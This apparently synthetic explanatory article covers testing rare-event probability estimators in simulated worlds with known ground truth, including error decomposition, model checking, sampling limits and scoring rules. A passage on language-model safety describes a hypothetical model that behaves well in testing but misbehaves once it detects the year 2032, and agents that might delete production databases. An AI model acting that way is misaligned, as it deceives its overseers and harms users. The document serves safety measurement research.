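# Synthetic environments with known ground truth for testing rare-event estimators

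## Why small probabilities are tested in worlds built for the purpose

A synthetic environment with known ground truth is a simulated world whose builder knows how likely a chosen event is, because the builder wrote the rules that produce it. Researchers use these worlds to test methods for estimating the probability of rare events, especially catastrophes that may happen once in a million or a billion trials. They give a method data from the simulation, or let it run the simulation a limited number of times, and compare its estimate with the true probability. They use simulations because the usual way to check a forecast, waiting and counting how often the event happens, fails when the event hardly ever happens.

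### What a clean record can show

Anyone can check a weather forecaster who often gives a 30% chance of rain by collecting the days with that forecast and seeing whether it rained on about three in ten. The same check doesn't work for an engineer who puts the daily chance of a machine's failure at one in a million. Thirty years without a failure would be consistent with that estimate, but just as consistent with one a thousand times smaller.

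Seeing no events in a set of trials only puts an upper limit on how likely the event is. If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for small p gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credited the formula to Hanley and recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming zero mortality for their keyhole operations. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about one in a hundred.

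If a million trials pass without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about three in a million, which is consistent with both one in a million and one in a billion. A run of a million trials would contain no events 37% of the time at the higher probability and 99.9% of the time at the lower. The result is therefore only 2.7 times as likely under the lower probability, which is weak evidence for choosing between values that differ by a factor of a thousand. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion trials without an event. Measuring a probability takes more trials than bounding it, because the relative error of a count is roughly 1/√(np), where n is the number of trials and p is the probability. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% requires about a hundred events, and so about a hundred million trials. These figures all assume independent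 trials under unchanging conditions, which few real records offer over such a span.

Running a computer model many times is faster than waiting for rare events to happen, and it can measure probabilities a few orders of magnitude smaller, but below that it fails for the same reason. Wu and Hilton (2024) named this problem low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property when that probability is too small for random sampling to measure. They note that when the probability is far below 1/n, the fraction of hits among n samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

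### A boiler in a simulated house

Suppose that a programmer simulates a house with a boiler. The boiler has a thermostat, which keeps the water from overheating, and a relief valve, which lets out steam if the thermostat fails. It bursts on any day when both parts are faulty. Each simulated day the program first draws the weather, with a hard frost on one day in 100. On a frosty day each part has a fault with probability 1 in 20, and on a mild day with probability 1 in 2,000; once the weather is settled, the two parts fail independently. The probability of a burst on any one day is then

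0.01 × (1/20)² + 0.99 × (1/2,000)² ≈ 0.000025,

or about 25 in a million, and nobody has had to wait for a boiler to burst.

The simulated house is a *test world*, a simulated environment built so that the probability of a chosen event is known. The burst is the *catastrophe*, the rare event whose probability someone wants to know, defined exactly inside the test world. Its *true probability* is 25 in a million. Frost that knocks out both parts is one *mechanism*, or causal route to the catastrophe. Two unrelated faults on the same mild day are another mechanism, and contribute about 1% of the total probability. The programmer could also write a *generator*, a program that draws different frost and fault rates for each of many houses and produces a daily log for each. All the houses it can produce, with the chance of each, make up a *family of worlds*.

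A learner receives 10,000 days of the log for one house, with the faults listed but not the weather. It will find about ten faults of each kind, and there is a three-in-four chance that it will find no burst. From these data it forms a *world model*, a representation that assigns probabilities to what happens next or after an action. In the simplest one, each part fails on one day in a thousand, independently of the other, which implies a burst on one day in a million. An *estimator* is any procedure, such as a formula, a sampling program or a neural network, that outputs a number for the probability of the catastrophe.

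### Two errors in one number

Most world models are too complicated for anyone to multiply out on paper, so the estimator has to run them. Say that it runs the learner's model for a million simulated days, sees two bursts, and reports two in a million. The report is too low by a factor of about twelve, and two things have gone wrong, in opposite directions. An identity separates them:

log(estimate / truth) = log(estimate / model's probability) + log(model's probability / truth)

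The first term on the right is the *computation error*, the gap between the estimate and what the world model implies. The second is the *model error*, the gap between what the world model implies and the truth. For the boiler, the equation in powers of ten is −1.1 = 0.3 − 1.4. Logarithms are useful here because the ratio is what matters at this scale. Plain subtraction would make the gap between two in a million and 25 in a million look negligible, at 0.000023.

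Simulating more days would remove the computation error but not the model error. In this case it would make the final answer slightly worse, since the estimate would settle at one in a million instead of two. Fixing the model would require weather data or some prior suspicion that the parts share a cause of failure. The two errors can also cancel, so a careless run of the wrong model that happened to return 25 in a million would look correct to anyone who checked only the final number against the truth.

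It therefore matters which error a test measures. Wu and Hilton had their estimators estimate how often a small language model produces a certain output. The language model is the whole world being studied, so the model error is zero by definition and the test measures only computation error. Each estimator could run the model about 65,000 times. Wu and Hilton compared the estimates with *reference probabilities* from about four billion runs. A reference probability is a stand-in for the true probability, measured by very heavy sampling and so slightly noisy. At the other extreme, some tests put learners in worlds so simple that the experimenter can work out the learner's probabilities exactly, which leaves only model error. A simulator trained on data and then sampled has both errors, and a test of its final estimate measures only their sum unless the experimenter also works out the probability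 the trained simulator implies.

### Who needs the number

Developers of language models are among those who need to estimate small probabilities. These models choose their words partly at random, so a model that nearly always answers a prompt safely may on rare occasions answer it dangerously. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million per message occurs about 2,500 times a day. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about agents, which are AI systems that run code, manage files and operate other software with little supervision. Even if only one agent run in a billion would delete a company's production database,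 such a deletion becomes a realistic prospect with a billion users.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave changes in circumstances more weight than scale as a reason to care about small probabilities. He imagined a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it newspapers with altered dates, but a capable model might spot the inconsistencies. It would then almost never behave badly in testing, but would do so all the time in 2032. A tiny probability of bad behaviour under test conditions may therefore be the only advance sign that the behaviour will become common later.

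Both kinds of developer need estimators for probabilities too small to measure by sampling, which also makes the estimates hard to check. Yang and colleagues got round this by constructing more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they could obtain reference probabilities independently of the estimator. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, caution against using known probabilities to correct estimates before scoring them. Some earlier tests, including Wu and Hilton's, did this by adjusting the estimators' raw outputs with a curve fitted to the known probabilities. No one will have those probabilities in deployment, so Parulekar and Liu use them only for scoring.

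The other group wants to base safety on the forecast itself. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, proposes a system called Scientist AI. Its core, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. A guardrail around the Predictor withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of harm by at least a set threshold. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction. LawZero also intends Scientist AI to block harmful actions by other AI systems. Bengio had earlier proposed run-time upper bounds on harm for a similar purpose in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

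A 30% risk would exceed any sensible threshold. It is harder to judge a request with one chance in 100,000 of contributing to a disaster, put to a system that answers millions of requests a day. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal version of the guardrail that uses the log-odds of harm. For small probabilities, the log-odds are almost the same as the logarithm of the probability, so the guardrail in effect compares the logarithms of two tiny probabilities, and errors like those in the boiler example directly affect the comparison. An error cancels if it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, but not if it affects only one of them, as when releasing the answer sets off a mechanism that the world model lacks.

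Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of error using three quantities: Q, the Predictor's actual output; Pₙ, the probability that exact Bayesian reasoning would give from the system's prior assumptions and its n pieces of data; and P*, the true distribution. More computation brings Q closer to Pₙ, but it can't bring Pₙ closer to P*, because that distance depends on the data and the prior. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, with danger measured by Pₙ. Whether Pₙ captures the relevant hazards is, they write, "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes from the safety case. A boiler model that omits the frost is one such mistake. The theorem doesn't cover these mistakes, so the evidence about them has to come from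 somewhere else, and in a test world an experimenter can at least measure how large they are.

### Choosing the answer first

Engineers who write programs to simulate airflow or heat met a similar difficulty decades ago. Their programs solve differential equations approximately, and nobody knows the exact solutions to the problems that interest them. *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* (Roache, 2019) explains a method in which the tester picks the solution first and then alters the problem to fit it.

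One of Roache's examples uses the Burgers equation, a simplified model of fluid flow:

uₜ + u·uₓ − α·uₓₓ = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, the subscripts mark rates of change in time and space, and α sets the viscosity. Take as the answer U = A + sin(x − Ct), a travelling wave. It does not solve the equation. Substituting it into the left-hand side leaves a remainder,

S = (A + sin B − C)·cos B + α·sin B, with B = x − Ct.

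The tester puts S on the right-hand side in place of zero, which makes U an exact solution of the altered equation. The tester then runs the program on that equation, with starting and boundary values taken from U, and repeats the run on finer and finer grids. The error should shrink at the rate theory predicts for the numerical method. For a second-order method, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to about a quarter. A slower rate often means a coding mistake. Roache and his colleague Steinberg first applied the technique systematically in the 1980s, to a program with some 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that no one could have checked by reading.

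The wave need not resemble any real fluid, because the test concerns only the mathematics, but it must exercise every term in the equation. Roache recalls misleading claims that commercial programs were accurate, based on tests with textbook flows in which the advection terms, which describe a fluid carrying its own motion along, play no part. Those tests would have missed a mistake in the advection terms. Test worlds have the same weakness. An estimator that assumes independent faults would pass easily in a simulated house without frost. Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, ran blind tests to see which coding mistakes the method exposes. They concluded that it catches mistakes that lower the order of accuracy but cannot catch some others. Roache gives the example of one that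 slows the program without changing its answer.

All of this is *verification*, which engineers distinguish from *validation*. Roache (1998), following Boehm and Blottner, described verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". Verification is mathematical, while validation needs observations of the physical world. Roache holds that verification should come first.

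Computation error falls under verification, but model error is harder to classify. For real boilers, it is a matter of validation and can be assessed only with evidence from real boilers. In a test world, the experimenter can measure it because the truth is known, but the measurement shows only how well a learner performs on the houses that one generator produces. Roache can ignore realism because a fluid program does the same arithmetic whether or not the flow is realistic. A learner's success, however, depends on how well its assumptions fit the world that produced its data, so good results in invented worlds may not carry over to the real one. This is known as the problem of *transfer*.

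## How a world is built so that its catastrophe probability is known

The probability of a burst in the simulated house took one line of arithmetic because the boiler had two parts and no faults carried over from one day to the next. When faults do persist, the arithmetic soon becomes unmanageable, and the builder needs another way to know the probability. The builder can choose a process that mathematicians have already solved, compute the probability from a complete list of the world's states, run the simulation billions of times and count the catastrophes, or insert catastrophes at a chosen rate.

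### A walk with a formula

One example is a counter that starts at 1. At each step it rises by one with probability 1/3 or falls by one with probability 2/3. The run ends safely if the counter reaches 0 before some higher level N, and in catastrophe if it reaches N first. The counter might represent the number of unrepaired faults in a machine whose repair crew fixes faults twice as fast as they occur. Mathematicians call this problem gambler's ruin. *Gambler's Ruin Problem* (Sigman, 2009) describes it as a gambler who wins or loses a dollar at a time and stops on going broke or reaching a target.

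Let hₖ be the probability of reaching N before 0 from level k. The standard derivation, as in LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin*, looks one step ahead:

hₖ = (1/3)·hₖ₊₁ + (2/3)·hₖ₋₁, with h = 0 at level 0 and h = 1 at level N.

Rearranging gives hₖ₊₁ − hₖ = 2(hₖ − hₖ₋₁), so the probability grows by twice as much at each level as at the one below. The increments from 0 up to N are therefore h₁, 2h₁, 4h₁ and so on, and they add up to (2^N − 1)·h₁. They must also add up to 1, so

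h₁ = 1/(2^N − 1).

This probability is about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ for N = 20 and 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for N = 30. Each added level roughly halves it, so the builder can make the catastrophe as rare as they like without extra work.

The shortest path from 1 to 20 is nineteen rises in a row, which has a probability of (1/3)¹⁹, or about 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Nearly all catastrophic runs also include falls, so an estimator that counted only the shortest path would underestimate the catastrophe probability by a factor of about 1,100.

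Some queues have formulas too. Pagano (2005), in *Efficient Rare Event Simulation*, gives the chance of waiting longer than x in a simple queue with one server, random arrivals at rate λ and random service at rate μ:

P(W > x) = (λ/μ)·e^(−(μ−λ)x)

If arrivals average one a minute and the server can handle two a minute, the probability of waiting more than 13.1 minutes is one in a million. Every further 2.3 minutes makes the wait ten times rarer. The builder can set any probability exactly in this queue, whereas in the walk the probability changes in steps of about a factor of two.

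Few processes have such formulas, and a small change to the rules can leave a process without one. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) includes a ten-step walk with normally distributed step sizes, where the rare event is climbing above 11 at any point. Raising that level makes the event rarer, just as raising N does. But the position can now be any real number and the walk stops after ten steps, so no comparably simple formula gives the probability. Worlds with formulas also leave a learner little to discover. Someone who knows that the data come from the walk to N has only one number to estimate, the chance of a rise, although a small error in it is magnified over many levels.

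### Solving a finite model

Looking one step ahead also works when the answer follows no neat pattern. It requires a world with a finite number of states, in which the chances of the next move depend only on the current state. Mathematicians call this a finite Markov chain. The builder specifies the probability P(s,t) of moving from each state s to each state t, and marks some states as bad. Let xₛ be the probability of ever reaching a bad state from s. For every state that is not itself bad but from which a bad state is reachable,

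xₛ = Σₜ P(s,t)·xₜ + bₛ,

where the sum runs over states of this same kind and bₛ is the chance of moving to a bad state in one step. There is one equation for each unknown. For the random walk with N = 3, the equations are x₁ = (1/3)·x₂ and x₂ = (2/3)·x₁ + 1/3. Their solution has x₁ = 1/7, which matches the formula.

Katoen proves in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that such a system has exactly one solution. Suppose there were two, and take a state where they differ most. The gap there is a weighted average of the gaps at the possible next states, so it can be the largest only if the gap at each of them is the same size. The same applies to the states after them, and so on until the chain reaches a bad state, where both solutions equal 1, so the largest gap must be zero.

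Programs called probabilistic model checkers set up and solve these equations from a description of the world in a modelling language. PRISM, one of the most widely used, first finds the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, then solves the linear equations for the rest. In a world that runs forever, like the simulated house, a burst is certain to happen eventually, so the useful quantity is the probability of a burst before a deadline. To calculate this, PRISM does one matrix multiplication per time step instead of solving the equations. The chance of at least one burst in the simulated house within a year is about 0.9%.

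If an agent can choose actions, the catastrophe has no single probability until the builder fixes how the agent chooses. Model checkers can compute the lowest and highest probabilities over all possible ways of choosing. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives a four-state example in which the probability of reaching the target from one state ranges from 0.5 to 1, depending on the choices.

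To change how rare the catastrophe is, the builder edits the transition probabilities or moves the bad states, then solves the model again. The model checker Storm can sometimes make this repetition unnecessary. It accepts symbols in place of some probabilities and returns the answer as a formula in those symbols (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*). The builder can then calculate the true probability for any setting, though the formula's size can grow exponentially with the number of symbols.

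Model checking gets harder as the number of states grows, but not as the event gets rarer. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with sampling, which slows down for rarer events. A machine with 20 parts, each working or broken, has about a million states, and one with 40 parts has about a trillion. Merging states that behave identically can greatly reduce the number. If the 40 parts are interchangeable, only the number of broken ones matters, so 41 states are enough. This merging isn't possible if all 40 parts are different.

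Numerical precision is the other limit. The usual procedure, value iteration, starts from zero and applies the equations repeatedly until the values settle. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, PRISM by default stops when no value changes by more than one part in a million. Users can choose an absolute threshold instead, but if it is set at one in a million, a probability that rises from zero to nine in ten million counts as unchanged. The relative rule can also fail, because in a slow-moving chain the values can change in tiny steps while still far from the answer. As Kohlen and colleagues note, the result at the stopping point can be arbitrarily wrong, whatever the threshold.

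A method called interval iteration solves this by running a second calculation downwards from one and stopping only when the upper and lower values are close together. This can be slow. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) mentions a model with only 41 states that needs seven million rounds.

Rounding can still make the result wrong. Hartmanns took a small chain in which the probability of reaching the goal is ½ + 10⁻¹⁸, and used PRISM and Storm to check whether it was at most ½. With default settings, both wrongly reported that it was, because double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, too few to distinguish the probability from ½. Both gave the right result with exact fractions, but these grow so long that the exact methods work only for fairly small models. Hartmanns instead rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound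 up at every operation, so the true probability stays between them.

A builder should compute the probability of a rare catastrophe directly, never as one minus the probability of safety, because double-precision numbers are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart near one but only about 10⁻²⁵ apart near 10⁻⁹. Builders should also be wary of shortcuts. One approximate method that PRISM offers for continuous-time models discards states with a probability below 10⁻¹² by default, and these might include the only route to a very rare catastrophe.

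The programs can also have bugs. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for one improved method has an omission that causes trouble on only one of 78 standard models. Their own version of interval iteration has a computer-checked proof of correctness. A builder without such a proof can at least check the solver's answer for the random walk against the formula.

Benchmark collections already contain some such worlds. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a friendly competition between tools that included a rare-event category with seven models and ten questions. The models represent queues, chemical reactions and fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to bring down a system. The probabilities range from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, for the failure of a hypothetical computer system, to about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, for an overflow in a network of seven queues. One question,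 closely related to the random walk, is how likely the second of three queues is to grow to six customers before it empties. The answer is 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### Counting hits over billions of runs

The organisers list exact values, shortened to a few digits, for eight of the ten questions. They have only statistical approximations for the other two, which makes disagreements harder to interpret. On a question about queues with an exact answer of 9.0 × 10⁻⁸, a sampling tool called DFTRES gave (1.3 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁸, which was clearly wrong. On a model of yeast cells with an approximate answer of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, the tool Modes gave (1.7 ± 0.05) × 10⁻⁶, but either the tool's result or the reference value could be wrong.

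Sampling is the only way to estimate the catastrophe probability in many worlds. It requires only a working simulation and a rule for recognising the catastrophe, so it can be used with neural networks and physics engines whose states can't be listed.

The drawback is the number of runs needed. The exact relative error of a frequency measured over n runs is √((1 − p)/(np)), which for small p is approximately the 1/√(np) given earlier. A relative error of 10% therefore takes a hundred million runs when p is one in a million, and a hundred billion when p is one in a billion. Tuffin points out in *Rare event simulation* that at one in a billion, even a single hit takes a billion runs on average, and that if there are no hits, the textbook confidence interval is [0, 0].

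Wu and Hilton's reference probabilities come from 2³² runs. With that many runs, an event of probability 10⁻⁹ produces about four hits, so the estimated probability has a relative error of 48%. An event of probability 10⁻⁵ produces about 43,000 hits, and the error is 0.5%. A builder who counts exactly four hits can say with 95% confidence only that the probability is between about 0.25 and 2.4 in a billion. Even a perfect estimator scored against such a reference probability will often seem to be wrong by half, because the reference is itself an estimate. Much of this noise averages out over hundreds of events, but the score for any single event remains unreliable.

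The number of simulation runs available to the builder limits how rare the catastrophe can be. Suppose the estimator may run the simulation 2¹⁶ times and the builder 2³² times. An event with a probability below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ may never occur in the estimator's runs, which makes the test hard. The builder can measure probabilities to within 10% only down to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. The test works best between these two values, a range of less than three powers of ten.

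Sampling also gives the builder no direct control over rarity. They can raise a threshold or change the inputs, but they must rerun everything to learn how rare the event has become. It is easier to define many candidate events, measure them all, and keep those in the desired range, but this selection biases the reference probabilities. Suppose the builder keeps every event with a measured probability of at least 10⁻⁹, which with 2³² runs means at least five hits. An event with a true probability of half that will get five or more hits about 7% of the time, and its reference probability will then be at least 2.3 times too high. If there are many such events just below the cut-off, the references at the rare end will be too high on average, and accurate estimators will seem to underestimate. A second set of runs, made after the selection and used only for the reference, removes the bias.

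### Planting the catastrophe

The remaining approach is to take a simulator that is too complicated to solve and add a catastrophe to it. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced a suitable simulator called Crafter-OO, a rewritten version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. A single structured record holds the entire state of the game, and a program computes the next state from that record and the player's action, with no hidden variables. Khan and colleagues also wrote tools for editing the state to set up particular scenarios. They tested whether a learner could work out the game's rules from one episode and didn't study rare events, but a builder can easily add a rule to a program organised this way.

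Suppose the builder adds an earthquake, which strikes at each step with probability r regardless of anything else in the game. The chance of at least one earthquake in T steps is 1 − (1 − r)ᵀ. For r = 10⁻¹⁰ and an episode of 10,000 steps, that is one in a million. The builder can choose any rate without analysing the rest of the game. However, a learner that has not seen an earthquake cannot infer that one could happen, because nothing else in the game is connected to it.

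Tying the catastrophe to a situation is more informative. For example, a builder could make the mine collapse with probability 1/50,000 the first time the player mines iron in an episode. The probability of a collapse is then 1/50,000 times the chance that the player mines iron at all. The builder doesn't know that chance, but it is large enough to measure. If the player mines iron in 5% of 10,000 trial episodes, the estimated probability of a collapse is one in a million, with a relative error of about 4%. Counting collapses directly would take more than 500 million episodes to reach that accuracy. The builder has to fix how the player behaves, because a player who avoids mines faces a smaller risk.

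A planted rule could fire whenever three independent conditions coincide, rather than on a separate random draw. If each condition holds in one episode out of 100, the rule would also fire once in a million episodes. A learner with 10,000 episodes would see each condition about 100 times and could estimate the chance of all three together quite well. But it would have no example of what happens when they coincide, and might leave the rule out of its world model. The conditions must also be independent. If something like the frost makes them occur together, the builder's figure will be too low for the same reason as the learner's estimate for the boiler.

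The planted rule must be the only way for the catastrophe to happen, so the builder should choose an event that the original game cannot produce. If the catastrophe is the player's death, its total probability is unknown, because the collapsing mine adds one in a million to the deaths from zombies, whose frequency nobody has worked out. The main weakness of this approach is that the builder knows the rate only of events they planted. Rare events that arise from interactions among the game's own rules, perhaps the most interesting ones, remain as hard to quantify as before.

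### From one world to a family

A single world makes a poor test, however the builder obtains the true probability. An estimator that always returned "one in a million" would be within 5% of the truth on the random walk with N = 20, but about a thousand times too low with N = 10 and about a thousand times too high with N = 30. Testing with several values of N reveals this failure, and a generator can vary much more than N.

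Researchers already test learned world models on collections of worlds, though mostly for other purposes. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* covers 43 small grid worlds, with 129 tasks that 517 people and five AI models attempted. After exploring a world freely, they answered questions that depend on the whole environment, not just what they had observed. A question about the probability of a catastrophe is of this type, since the answer may depend on parts of the world that an ordinary run never reaches.

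To cover several orders of magnitude evenly, a generator should draw the exponent of the catastrophe probability uniformly at random, rather than the probability itself. If it draws a fault rate uniformly between zero and one in a thousand, 90% of the worlds will have a rate within a factor of ten of the maximum, and only one world in a thousand will have a rate below one in a million. Drawing the exponent so that probabilities range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ puts half of the worlds below one in a million. The average over all the worlds is still about 72 in a million, because the most dangerous sixth contributes 90% of it. An estimator given this distribution but no data from the particular world should put the chance of a catastrophe at 72 in a million, even though the true probability in that world is very likely different. The tester has to specify which of the two numbers an estimator should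 report.

The number of mechanisms matters as much as the total probability. Frost accounts for about 99% of the bursts in the simulated house, so an estimator that finds only the frost is off by about 1%. If ten mechanisms contributed equally, finding just one would make the estimate ten times too low. The error can be far larger in the competition's chemical models, where the tool Ragtimer finds routes to the rare event, expands them into a partial model, and reports a lower bound on the probability. Andriushchenko and colleagues report a bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ for a two-reaction system with a single shortest route, very close to the true 3.06 × 10⁻⁷. For the yeast model, which has eight reactions, cycles and many shortest routes, the bound was 2.3 × 10⁻²⁸, against a reference of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. A generator that produced only worlds like the two-reaction system would have made Ragtimer look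 nearly perfect.

The author must also decide what the learner observes. In 100,000 runs of the random walk with N = 20, there will probably be no catastrophe, but about 98 runs will reach level 10 and about three will reach level 15. These near misses show that each level is about half as likely as the one below, and a learner could extrapolate from there to level 20. The earthquake world has no near misses, so a learner that hasn't seen an earthquake has only its prior assumptions to go on. The random walk would therefore test how well the learner extrapolates, while the earthquake world would test its prior assumptions, even if the catastrophes were equally rare.

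*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) provides simple physics scenes with explicit settings for the training data, such as the range of initial velocities. The scenes involve no chance, so they have no catastrophe probabilities as they stand. A builder could add one by drawing a ball's initial speed at random and counting any speed above some limit as a catastrophe. The training data could then include speeds right up to the limit or stop well short of it.

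The builder can also control the data by generating many logs and discarding any that contain a catastrophe, but this changes what can be inferred from the remaining logs. Normally, 10,000 days without a burst are evidence that bursts are rare. After this filtering they aren't, because the learner would receive a log without bursts however common bursts were. A learner that doesn't know about the filter will conclude that the boiler is safer than it is, and the tester will blame the learner for an error caused by the data.

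## How an estimate is scored against a known tiny probability

Suppose the true probability is p and an estimator returns q. The most familiar measure of error, the squared difference (q − p)², is almost useless when both numbers are tiny. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the squared difference is about 10⁻¹⁰, which looks near-perfect even though the estimate is 100,000 times too low. An estimate of twice the true probability scores no better. When errors are averaged over many worlds, the most common catastrophes also dominate the total. A 10% error on a probability of 10⁻³ adds a hundred times as much as estimating zero for a probability of 10⁻⁵.

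Forecasters who have only outcomes to go on meet the same difficulty with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. The average score for a forecast q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Lower scores are better, and the forecast affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p. On average, then, a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. This makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves. Bad forecasts of rare events can still score well, however. By the formula, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast of more than twice the true probability. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that the score encourages forecasts that are very small or zero.

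### Losses that depend on the ratio

The usual remedy is to score the ratio of the estimate q to the true probability p. The simplest such loss is the squared difference between their logarithms, (log₁₀ q − log₁₀ p)², which is 1 for a tenfold error in either direction and 4 for a hundredfold error, however rare the event.

Wu and Hilton preferred a loss based on the Itakura–Saito divergence, which comes from 1960s research on telephony:

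p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

If the estimate is ten times too low, p/q is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. If it is ten times too high, p/q is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. For a hundredfold error, the losses are 94 and 3.6. For large errors, the loss grows in proportion to the error factor when the estimate is too low, but only with the logarithm of that factor when it is too high.

A loss based on the ratio q/p doesn't necessarily penalize underestimates heavily. Yang and colleagues point out that relative squared error, (q/p − 1)², penalizes overestimates more heavily than underestimates. The loss for an underestimate never exceeds 1, even when the estimate is zero, while a tenfold overestimate gives a loss of 81 and a hundredfold overestimate gives 9,801.

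The Itakura–Saito loss is proper and squared log error isn't, which matters when the data leave the probability uncertain. Suppose a family of worlds has catastrophe probabilities whose exponents are spread evenly from −9 to −3, and an estimator has no data from the world it is scored on. Its average Itakura–Saito loss is lowest if it reports the mean probability, 72 in a million. Its average squared log error is lowest if it reports the probability at the middle exponent, one in a million. Scoring by log error therefore favors an estimate 72 times lower than the frequency of catastrophes across the family. That may suit a tester who wants the right order of magnitude in a typical world, but an insurer who set premiums that way would collect too little to cover its claims.

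### Estimates of exactly zero

If none of a sampler's draws contain the catastrophe, its estimate is zero, and both the log error and the Itakura–Saito loss are infinite. A single zero estimate among hundreds of events would make the average infinite too.

Wu and Hilton avoided this by replacing each estimate x with a·xᶜ + b before scoring it. The constant b turns every zero into a small positive number, while a shifts the other estimates on a logarithmic scale and c stretches them. They chose the three constants to minimise the loss against the known probabilities, separately for each method and each distribution of inputs. To limit overfitting, they scored each event with constants fitted to the other events. Each estimate is still adjusted using a few hundred known probabilities of the same kind, which is why Parulekar and Liu reject the fit.

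Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, is finite at zero without any fitting:

B(p, q) = ∫ₚ^q (t − p)·(t + ε)^−α dt

The integral runs from the true probability p to the estimate q. Its integrand at each point t is the distance from p to t, multiplied by a weight (t + ε)^−α that is largest near zero. The small constant ε keeps the weight finite at t = 0, and so the loss is finite when q = 0. For any positive weight, the loss is zero only at q = p, and the rule is proper.

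The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes an underestimate relative to an overestimate by the same factor. With ε = 0, setting α = 0 gives half the squared error and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The two penalties are equal at α = 1.5, with underestimates penalized more above that value and overestimates more below it. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods and between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. For a fixed ratio q/p, the raw loss is proportional to p^(2−α), so it depends on how rare the event is unless α = 2. Parulekar and Liu cancel this dependence by multiplying the loss by p^(α−2) before averaging. They can also include a factor p^−γ to give the rarest events extra weight.

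| Estimate ÷ truth | Squared log error | Itakura–Saito (α = 2) | Shifted-Power, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 9 | 992 | 59 |
| 1/100 | 4 | 94 | 16 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.6 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | set by ε |

*(The last two columns take ε as negligible except in the bottom row.)*

The bottom row is the weak point because the penalty for an estimate of zero, though finite, is chosen by the tester. With α = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the penalty is about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. Making ε a hundred times smaller would raise both figures roughly tenfold. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude and found that the comparison between their two leading methods, neither of which tends to return zeros, hardly changed. The losses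 of the methods that often return zero fell steeply as ε grew, and at the largest values these methods compared differently with the others, so their scores depend partly on the tester's choice of ε.

Yang and colleagues deal with zeros differently. They run each estimator many times on the same event, count a zero as an infinite error, and report the 95th percentile of the absolute log error. A score of 1 means that at least 95% of the runs came within a factor of ten of the true probability. The score is infinite if more than one run in twenty returns zero. Otherwise, a zero raises the score no more than other large errors would.

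### Rankings that reverse

The choice of loss can decide which estimator scores better. Suppose one estimator is ten times too high in every world, while another is exactly right in nine worlds out of ten and a hundred times too low in the tenth. The second has the lower average squared log error, 0.4 against 1, but the first has the lower average Itakura–Saito loss, 1.4 against 9.4.

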